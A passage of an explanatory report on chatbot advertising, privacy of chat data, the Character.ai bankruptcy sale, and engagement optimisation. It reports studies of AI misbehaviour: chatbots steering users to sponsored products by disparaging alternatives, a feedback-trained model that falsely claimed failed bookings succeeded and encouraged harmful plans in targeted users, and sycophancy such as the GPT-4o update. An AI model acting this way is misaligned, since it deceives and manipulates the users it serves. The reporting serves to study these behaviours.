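Salvi and colleagues made that comparison with 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models, which showed no reliable differences.

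| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

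The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

Changing from a search page to a chat made little difference, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Labels and a warning barely reduced that effect, and the reduction could also be chance. The survey question was about perceived bias, and some people may have read "Sponsored" without concluding that the chatbot's opinion was biased, so the score of 35.1% does not mean that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels.

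The models persuaded partly through what they wrote about the other books. They used 67 more words on average to describe sponsored books, and they attached warnings and reservations to the alternatives. Chats with more of these reservations were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that shoppers should look at how a chatbot describes the options it does not recommend.

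Participants in this experiment didn't spend their own money. The closest they came to a purchase was deciding, at the end, whether to exchange their chosen book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random and were probably about as good as the rest, so participants had little reason to regret choosing them. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

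In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was just as strong when the chatbot appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced people, but significantly less.

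In another experiment, described in ProMarket, people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products. The evidence from people's choices is now fairly strong, but a large trial in which people spend their own money would give a better estimate of the losses in ordinary shopping.

### The cost to 1,000 travellers

The flight experiments allow a rough estimate of how much users could overpay. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,350 and an equally good one at $600, the midpoints of the price ranges that Maier and colleagues used. At a steering rate of 46.9%, the assistant recommends the expensive flight to 469 of them. If they all follow the advice, they overpay by $750 each, or $351,750 in total.

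Many people would notice the price and refuse. If only 40% of the 469 accept the recommendation, the loss is $140,700, an average of about $141 for each of the 1,000 travellers. With the table request, the steering rate falls to 1.0% and the loss to $3,000.

At a commission of 10%, the operator earns $135 on each sponsored ticket, or about $25,000 in total. Travellers lose more than five dollars for every dollar the operator gains, and the airline receives most of the difference. The 40% is an assumption. The real figure could be far lower when both prices are on the screen, or higher when the assistant leaves out the cheaper flight or books the ticket itself.

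### Free access and relevant offers

The main argument for advertising is that it lets people who cannot afford a subscription use a good assistant. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that the company's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about one dollar per user per year, although many users see no advertisements. If one user in 750 overpaid by $750 for a flight each year, users would lose as much as the advertising brings in.

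The comparison leaves out free access, which may be worth far more than a dollar to someone who uses the chatbot to study or find work. This is an argument for advertisements beside the answer. It would justify bias inside the answer only if separate advertisements could not raise enough money, and OpenAI's revenue suggests they can raise a good deal.

Still, operators have a financial reason to let chatbots promote sponsored products. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, placing sponsored books first in a chat hardly changed what people chose, but having the chatbot actively persuade them more than doubled the share who picked a sponsored book. If the same holds for other products, advertisers will pay more for a chatbot's endorsement than for a position on the screen. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT users, though these would not necessarily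 change the main answer.

Advertisers also argue that chatbots can make more relevant offers because people tell them what they need and can spend. Greubel and colleagues provide some evidence that a chatbot's influence can be useful. When their chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. But an auction also depends on what advertisers will pay, and the highest bidder may not have the best product.

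There is little evidence that the offers are relevant. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on advertising, and a partner that found more than 80% of the visitors from its advertisements were new customers, but both figures measure what sellers gained. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that advertisements attracted clicks at a reasonable rate but appeared in conversations on unrelated subjects, and that the problem arose after users clicked.

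Users' preferences may not give operators a reason to be open about advertising either. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same chatbot answer with the same advertisement in different positions. They tended to like an answer less when the advertisement was easier to notice. When the advertisement was labelled, they preferred it at the end. An operator that tries several layouts and keeps the one users like best could therefore end up with advertisements that few people notice.

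## What the chatbot collects and where it goes

An operator must keep some of what a user types to match an advertisement to the conversation or remember a shoe size. Users often type more than the task needs. The shopper who wanted waterproof boots under £120 might add that a doctor has ordered daily walks after a heart attack, and that money has been tight since a redundancy in March. The operator receives these medical and financial details too, although the assistant needs only the size, purpose and price.

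### After the last message

The operator usually logs the account, time, device and internet address along with the conversation. A fact saved to the app's memory, such as "recovering from a heart attack", can remain after the chat is deleted, so a user who wants it gone may have to delete both the chat and the saved memory.

Operators also have staff or contractors read some conversations, either in samples checked for quality or because a filter has flagged them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserve the right to have humans read chats, but only Google warns users of this in the chat interface. Removing the account name from a transcript doesn't make it anonymous if the user has mentioned a name, an employer or a town. *User Privacy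 and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six developers' privacy policies, cites journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists were able to identify at least one user.

The developer may then train a model on the conversation. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, so the model contains no stored passage that anyone could find and remove, but models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text. The chance that the shopper's remark about a heart attack will resurface for a stranger is probably very small, but King and colleagues point out that the risk is hard to estimate and that research suggests it isn't zero.

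To target advertising, the operator needs only a conclusion about the user, such as "interested in walking" or "short of money". Christakis found that personalised advertising in ChatGPT is on by default and, if memory is also on, draws on past chats and stored memories. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that advertisers never see conversations, even though it uses them to help decide who sees which advertisement. But if a lender's offer appears only beside chats about debt, the lender can guess the circumstances of everyone who clicks on it.

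Other companies also handle the data, including hosting firms, safety auditors and services the user has connected to the chatbot. All five companies in Christakis's comparison promise not to sell user data. Christakis accepts those promises as genuine, but found that users usually can't tell which contractors may read a conversation or under what safeguards.

Deleting a chat undoes only part of this. If a reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google can keep it, detached from the account, for up to three years after the user deletes it. Courts can also order companies to keep deleted chats. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a US federal court order of May 2025 that required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations users had deleted. That general duty ended in September 2025. A model that has already learned from a conversation also stays in use after the conversation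 is deleted.

### Why a chat reveals more than a click

A retailer learns from a click on a pair of boots that someone looked at them, and might guess the reason from other clicks. A shopper talking to a chatbot might state the reason and also mention a diagnosis and a financial problem. Christakis makes a similar comparison with search engines. Someone who searches for headache and nausea discloses a worry, but might tell a chatbot how long the headaches have lasted, that their spouse doesn't know, and that they can't afford a specialist until next month. King and colleagues add that the context can be more sensitive than the fact itself. For example, knowing that someone got HIV from injecting drugs can be more sensitive than knowing only that they have HIV.

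Christakis calls this a difference in kind. That may go too far, since years of searches can also reveal an illness or an affair. But someone has to piece a search history together, whereas a chat is already a connected account, and a language model can easily summarise thousands of them. A chatbot can also prompt users for more. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says in Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) that the more information a system has about a user, the easier it becomes to make "escalating requests for private details" feel natural. Confiding in a chatbot can deepen a user's attachment to it.

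Many users expect more protection than they get. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, cited by Christakis, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. In a British study of chatbot users, 76% lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis knew of no large representative study that had asked people in different countries what they think happens to a chat after they send it.

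### Meta's change of 16 December 2025

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, videos and advertisements they see on its apps. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots. The company compares this with what it learns when someone likes a page about hiking, which is fair for that topic, but people also tell an assistant many things they would never reveal through likes or posts.

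*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, examines the revised policy. Facebook collects prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback. It also records what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. Someone who never opens Meta AI can therefore appear in its records because a friend asked it how to answer a difficult message from them.

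Meta combines information only from accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, its tool for linking profiles. A chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp can therefore affect what appears on Facebook or Instagram only if the user has linked WhatsApp to those accounts.

Meta also says it does not show advertisements based on conversations about a user's health, religion, politics, philosophy, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation, or membership of a trade union. In the notice, Meta made no such promise about recommended posts and groups. Debt, divorce, bereavement and loneliness are not on the list. Many conversations also mix topics. Meta could disregard the boots shopper's heart attack and still use the shopper's interest in walking and tight budget.

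The change covered "most regions", but at launch it excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, Meta offered no setting to keep AI conversations out of personalisation altogether. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, which changes the advertisements they see but does not stop Meta from using the chats. They can keep their own prompts out only by avoiding the AI features.

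In October 2025, 36 advocacy groups asked the FTC to suspend Meta's plan to use AI chatbot data while it investigated. According to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), the groups objected that chats often contain details about health and relationships, and that Meta had neither asked for consent nor promised extra security. They wanted the FTC to treat the practice as unfair and deceptive, enforce its existing orders against Meta, and complete a long-delayed change to its 2020 order that would stop Meta from making money from minors' data. Meta announced the plan more than two months ahead, which weakens the charge of deception. The complaint about consent is stronger, because advance notice is of little use to people who cannot refuse.

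Meta went ahead, and in 2026 it also began using data from other businesses to personalise its chatbot. These businesses report people's purchases and online activity to Meta, which already used the information for advertising. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced in June that the information would also shape users' feeds and Meta AI's replies, from July in the United States and several other countries. Someone who had bought a tent, for example, might see more videos about camping. Meta said it was collecting no new data, but it removed a setting that had let users disconnect this activity from their accounts. Users can still refuse personalisation, but Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* points out that this does not stop the collection.

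Chats therefore influence advertisements, and purchases influence the chatbot's answers. This could make the answers more useful, but it could also steer wealthier users towards expensive options, as in the flight experiments.

### Encryption and the operator's bot

An ordinary WhatsApp chat with Meta AI is less private than one between two people, although users might assume otherwise because the app is known for encrypting messages. When two people write to each other, the sender's phone scrambles the message and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it, so Meta's servers pass on text they cannot read. When someone writes to Meta AI, the recipient is Meta's own model. Encryption can protect the message on the way, but the model needs readable text to produce an answer, so the operator can read an ordinary chat when it arrives. The same is true of a retailer's assistant or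 an AI companion.

Meta's Incognito Chat, launched on WhatsApp on 13 May 2026, processes messages in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. By default, the conversation disappears when the session ends. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta's engineers and commercial systems have no access to the content, which is also kept out of Meta's logs. Meta says other companies can still see the questions and answers in their own incognito modes.

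Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls the mode the closest functional equivalent to encryption between people. Christakis, who directs the forum's European research, had earlier proposed a "Sealed Mode" of this kind, so the praise is not neutral. The mode still protects users much better than a promise not to read their chats, but less well than encryption between two phones, because readable text exists briefly on Meta's servers and users depend on sound hardware and competent outside audits.

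Incognito Chat also has drawbacks. Meta cannot train on these chats or easily build a memory from them, and its staff cannot review one that turns dangerous, although automatic checks continue inside the sealed environment. The mode is optional, so Meta can still use ordinary conversations with Meta AI for advertising.

### How the large operators compare

King and colleagues read 28 documents from six US developers. They mainly used the policies from May 2025 but also accounted for Anthropic's later change. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The table combines their findings with Christakis's, so the entries for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are more recent than the others.

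| Assistant | Trains on chats by default | How users can refuse | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A setting that leaves chat history intact | Some indefinitely; temporary chats for 30 days |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity", which also stops chats from being saved | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | A setting | 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off |
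| Copilot | Yes | A setting | Limited periods |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear method | Indefinitely |
| Amazon Nova | Apparently | No clear method | Indefinitely |

Even the companies with fixed retention periods seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A written policy shows only what a company allows itself to do. The company may do less, and outsiders cannot easily check.

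Opting out of training can be harder than the table suggests. If ChatGPT users who have opted out click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, the whole conversation can still be used for training, and Grok's feedback buttons work the same way. Google users have to give up an ordinary chat history to opt out. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an appeal to guilt. Most people never change a default, so these details affect fewer users than the default does.

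Policies on minors differed too. Anthropic did not accept users under 18. Microsoft accepted them but did not train Copilot on logged-in minors' chats. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no separate treatment for teenagers, so King and colleagues concluded that all three probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

Companies can offer AI features without training on users' data. Apple handles many AI requests on the user's device and sends harder ones to servers. It says these servers use the data only to answer the request. Axios notes that this limits how much Apple can personalise its assistant.

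Users of a chatbot inside another company's app may need to read two sets of policies, one from that company and one from the model's developer. Developers typically don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, so a shopper's chat with a retailer may be better protected from use by the developer than the same chat in ChatGPT. But the retailer also keeps its own log of the chat, which is covered by its own rules.

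European law also requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing Italian users' data as of February 2023, when the Garante ordered it to stop. It also found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that the app did not check ages, even though the company said it excluded minors. The Garante could penalise these failures without showing that any conversations had leaked. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

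### Private chats in search results

In one well-documented leak, people discovered in the summer of 2025 that some shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches. ChatGPT lets users create a link to show a conversation to someone else. These users had also ticked a box that made the chat "discoverable", but many apparently had not understood that strangers could find it. OpenAI removed the option after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats where search engines could index them, with the user's name removed.

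Only chats that people had chosen to share were exposed, so the incident is weak evidence of how well OpenAI protects the rest. It does show that a small design decision can make a private conversation public. A name in the text would still identify the user, and an unusual combination of job, town and illness might too.

### The bankruptcy of Character.ai

A privacy promise is less secure when the company behind it runs out of money. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought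 to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims as far as the law allowed. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but not for the app or the chats. Other bidders could compete for the app and its users' accounts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Character.ai had more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to minors. Its data included chats, profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores it had given to users it flagged. Some chats contained sexual exchanges, and in others users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters presented as therapists and physicians. Character.ai had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." During tests by two consumer groups, a therapist character had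 promised that anything shared would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale of Character.ai had to deal with child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' data, and they set nine conditions for a buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the standard contract that the company filed on 5 November. Judge Brendan Shannon had already indicated that the states' objections to the bidding rules would fail, but the states could still seek protections in the order approving the sale.

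Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening offer of $10 million for Character.ai's app. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company, which was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.ai selected it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the deal depended on a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again. The coalition opposing this, which had grown to 42 attorneys general by then, objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

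In their objection of 20 November, the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, since deleting a chat leaves the model unchanged. They had precedents, though neither involved a bankrupt company whose creditors were waiting for the proceeds. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built from the data of children under 13. It imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. Jones argues that the court should delay the sale until it knows how Character.ai built its models. This may be feasible, since the company told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

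Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. That is about $1.50 per US account, a price that also covers the app, the brand and the models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories. Many users would be upset to lose them, but the new owner could ask each person for permission at the next login and delete the chats of those who refuse or never return.

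The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This meets one of the most serious objections, but only for minors whom Character.ai has identified. The account of a child who gave a false age could be transferred as an adult's. The sale includes the models and anything they learned from minors' conversations, and the company did not explain in its announcement what would happen to the records left behind.

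As of 5 December 2026, Shannon had not approved the sale. The hearing had been moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. Smirks and Pangs, which was less than three weeks old when it won the auction, has said it will maintain Character.ai's privacy standards. Adult users will be relying on its word unless the contract or the court's order makes that commitment binding.

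## How apps keep people talking

Operators that store their users' chats can use them to learn which replies keep people writing. Those that depend on subscriptions or advertising have a financial reason to do so.

### Turning engagement into a score

The operator first collects signals from users. Some are ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Others come from behaviour, such as whether the user wrote back, asked for a different reply, or returned the next day. The operator then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict one of these signals from a conversation and a proposed reply. The operator can have the chatbot write several replies to each message and send the one the reward model scores highest. It can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

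An operator is unlikely to score replies on engagement alone, because useless replies drive people away. A simple score that combines the two aims is:

score = H + w × P

Here H is the helpfulness of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the predicted chance that the user writes back, and w is the weight the operator gives to getting an answer.

Suppose someone asks late at night which of two shirts to wear to a job interview at nine the next morning. Reply A recommends the blue one and wishes the user good luck. It has an H of 0.9 and a P of 0.2. Reply B also recommends the blue one, but adds that the interview sounds like a huge moment and asks what the user is most afraid of. Its P is higher than Reply A's, at 0.7, but its H is lower, also at 0.7, because the user needs to sleep.

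| Weight on a reply (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.91 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |

The chatbot's choice changes at w = 0.4, which is the difference in helpfulness (0.2) divided by the difference in the chance of a reply (0.5). Above that value, it chooses the message that keeps a tired person awake, even without an instruction to do so.

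The operator also has to estimate H, often from users' ratings. If generous ratings raise the sympathetic reply's measured helpfulness to 0.85, B scores higher once w exceeds 0.1. A follow-up question is sometimes the most helpful part of a reply, such as when a chatbot asks someone with a headache whether they have hit their head. In such cases the same reply scores higher on both terms, so the weight does not affect the choice.

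### Chai's experiment

Chai is a companion app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the company's unusually open account of how it kept users talking. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a very small model by today's standards. Chai had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

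Chai labelled past replies automatically. One method counted a reply as good if the user kept writing and as bad if the conversation ended there. Another counted it as bad if the user pressed the button to generate a different reply. Chai trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers followed groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

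| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length (%) | Change in retention at day 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| The user does not ask for a new version | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise means 13 people were still using the app for every 10 who would have been without the reward model. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, and the gap between the last two could be chance. The version that lengthened conversations most seems to have raised retention least, which suggests that longer chats do not necessarily make people more likely to return.

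The paper is unfinished, with the letter X in several places where a number should be. The abstract gives gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot. The general finding is still credible because the groups were large and the effects were well outside the margins of error. Chai did not measure whether the extra use benefited people.

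### Learning whom to manipulate

A system that learns from approval can learn to win it in ways its developer never wanted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with a small Llama model that already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

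In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot told them about it, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

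Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for that. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the users did. The model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An operator that looked only at average behaviour could easily have missed this. The model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

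The remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of their trips instead.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part. The experiment is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not show that any operator's chatbot has learned to do this. The researchers supplied the background details in short descriptions, but a chatbot with a memory has similar information about its real users.

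### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-documented case in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

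OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

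OpenAI's account is strong evidence of how the company made the decision, since it had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. The account is weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not report testing each one separately.

Other research suggests that user feedback is only part of the explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, in which models learn from people's choices between replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the text and example conversations that developers choose for the earlier stages.

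Human ratings favour agreement, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three large collections of ratings. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Neither study tested ChatGPT's feedback buttons, so both are compatible with OpenAI's account. Even a slight preference for agreement in the ratings may be enough to make an already sycophantic model more so.

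### Do people want to be flattered?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports that 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. In one test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

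The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had been instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

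Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, so developers have little incentive to reduce it. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for sycophancy's effect on people's judgement. It had no neutral chatbot, so the 13% difference in willingness to return is between people who were flattered and people who were told they had behaved immorally. Most people would rather not return to an adviser who had just condemned them, even if flattery had no appeal of its own. The experiment also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they returned.

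Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a comparison closer to the choice a developer faces. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and sharing money, with either no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

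Both results can be right. People may dislike a chatbot that condemns them without wanting more flattery than current models provide. A quarrel with a sister also involves a person's self-image, unlike an investment exercise. If Conlon and Schwardmann's result holds for personal conversations, operators have some commercial reason to keep sycophancy at about its present level, but little to increase it.

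In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the side a participant already favoured than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who decided without a chatbot, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The researchers attribute the convergence to useful information in the chats and to people making allowance for some flattery. This benefit almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

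### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial preference than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a factual claim moves towards the user's apparent view. A score of 0 means that it does not move, and a score of 20 means that it moves about a fifth of the way. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored close to 0 in ordinary conversation, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. All 18 models tested did worse when the user assigned a task that assumed a doubtful claim was true. On these tasks, the leading models scored from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable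 5 at 19.

A model can therefore do well on one sycophancy test and poorly on another. For example, a chatbot may refuse to agree with a false claim but still give a user four reasons to take a job and one reason not to. Small changes in a test also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which the measured rate of sycophancy changed substantially when the user's view was phrased as a question instead of a statement.

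Average sycophancy scores may also understate how much chatbots defer to people who want personal advice. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a user's fairly confident opinion had little effect on most questions, because the models had settled answers to them. On questions where a model's own repeated answers were split almost evenly, the opinion moved its answer about 40 percentage points more. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and did not move at all. Many personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a partner, probably belong in this uncertain group.

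### Features that bring people back

Memory makes a chatbot more useful because people don't have to explain their circumstances again. It also makes leaving harder, because they would have to start over with a rival's chatbot. And it can increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. On average, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Real apps' memory is patchier than these concentrated profiles of invented people, so its effect may be weaker. OpenAI said after its rollback that memory had worsened sycophancy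 in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

Voice lets a conversation continue while the user cooks or drives, and a sympathetic tone can make it feel more personal. A persona, a character with a name and a history, gives people a story to return to. A friendship or romance with a character has no set end, unlike a shopper's question about which boots to buy. It is uncertain how much a human manner by itself keeps people talking. Cheng and colleagues found that warm, informal wording changed neither people's judgements nor their wish to return, but they tested a single written reply, which is very different from months with the same character.

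A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. A longer streak is a bigger loss, so a user on day 90 has a reason to open the app even with nothing to say. Replika has given users coins for daily visits, which they can spend on clothes for their character. Some apps also reserve intimacy for users who pay or keep talking. Replika has limited romantic relationships to paying subscribers, and Ani, a character that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, had an affection score that rose as people talked to her and unlocked more sexual behaviour.

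Even speed has an effect. When Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Some chatbots also message users first. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor that was helping to train customisable chatbots for Meta. These bots could send a follow-up message that referred to an earlier conversation, for example asking whether a film fan had discovered any new soundtracks. Meta confirmed it was testing the feature. A bot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the follow-up, the bot was not to send another.

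Those limits would prevent the worst pestering. A reminder can also be welcome, such as a question about how an interview went. But a message from a character can feel like one from a friend, so ignoring it may feel rude, unlike dismissing an ordinary notification. Some companion characters also put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye.

### What operators intend

Chai set out to increase conversation length and retention, and it published the results. The leaked guidelines for Meta's chatbots also listed better retention as an aim, alongside value for users. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up data in training and that it considers both ratings and usage patterns when testing a model before release. It has not said that it trained GPT-4o to prolong conversations, and its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The claim that OpenAI tolerated flattery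 to increase use is an inference from its commercial interests.

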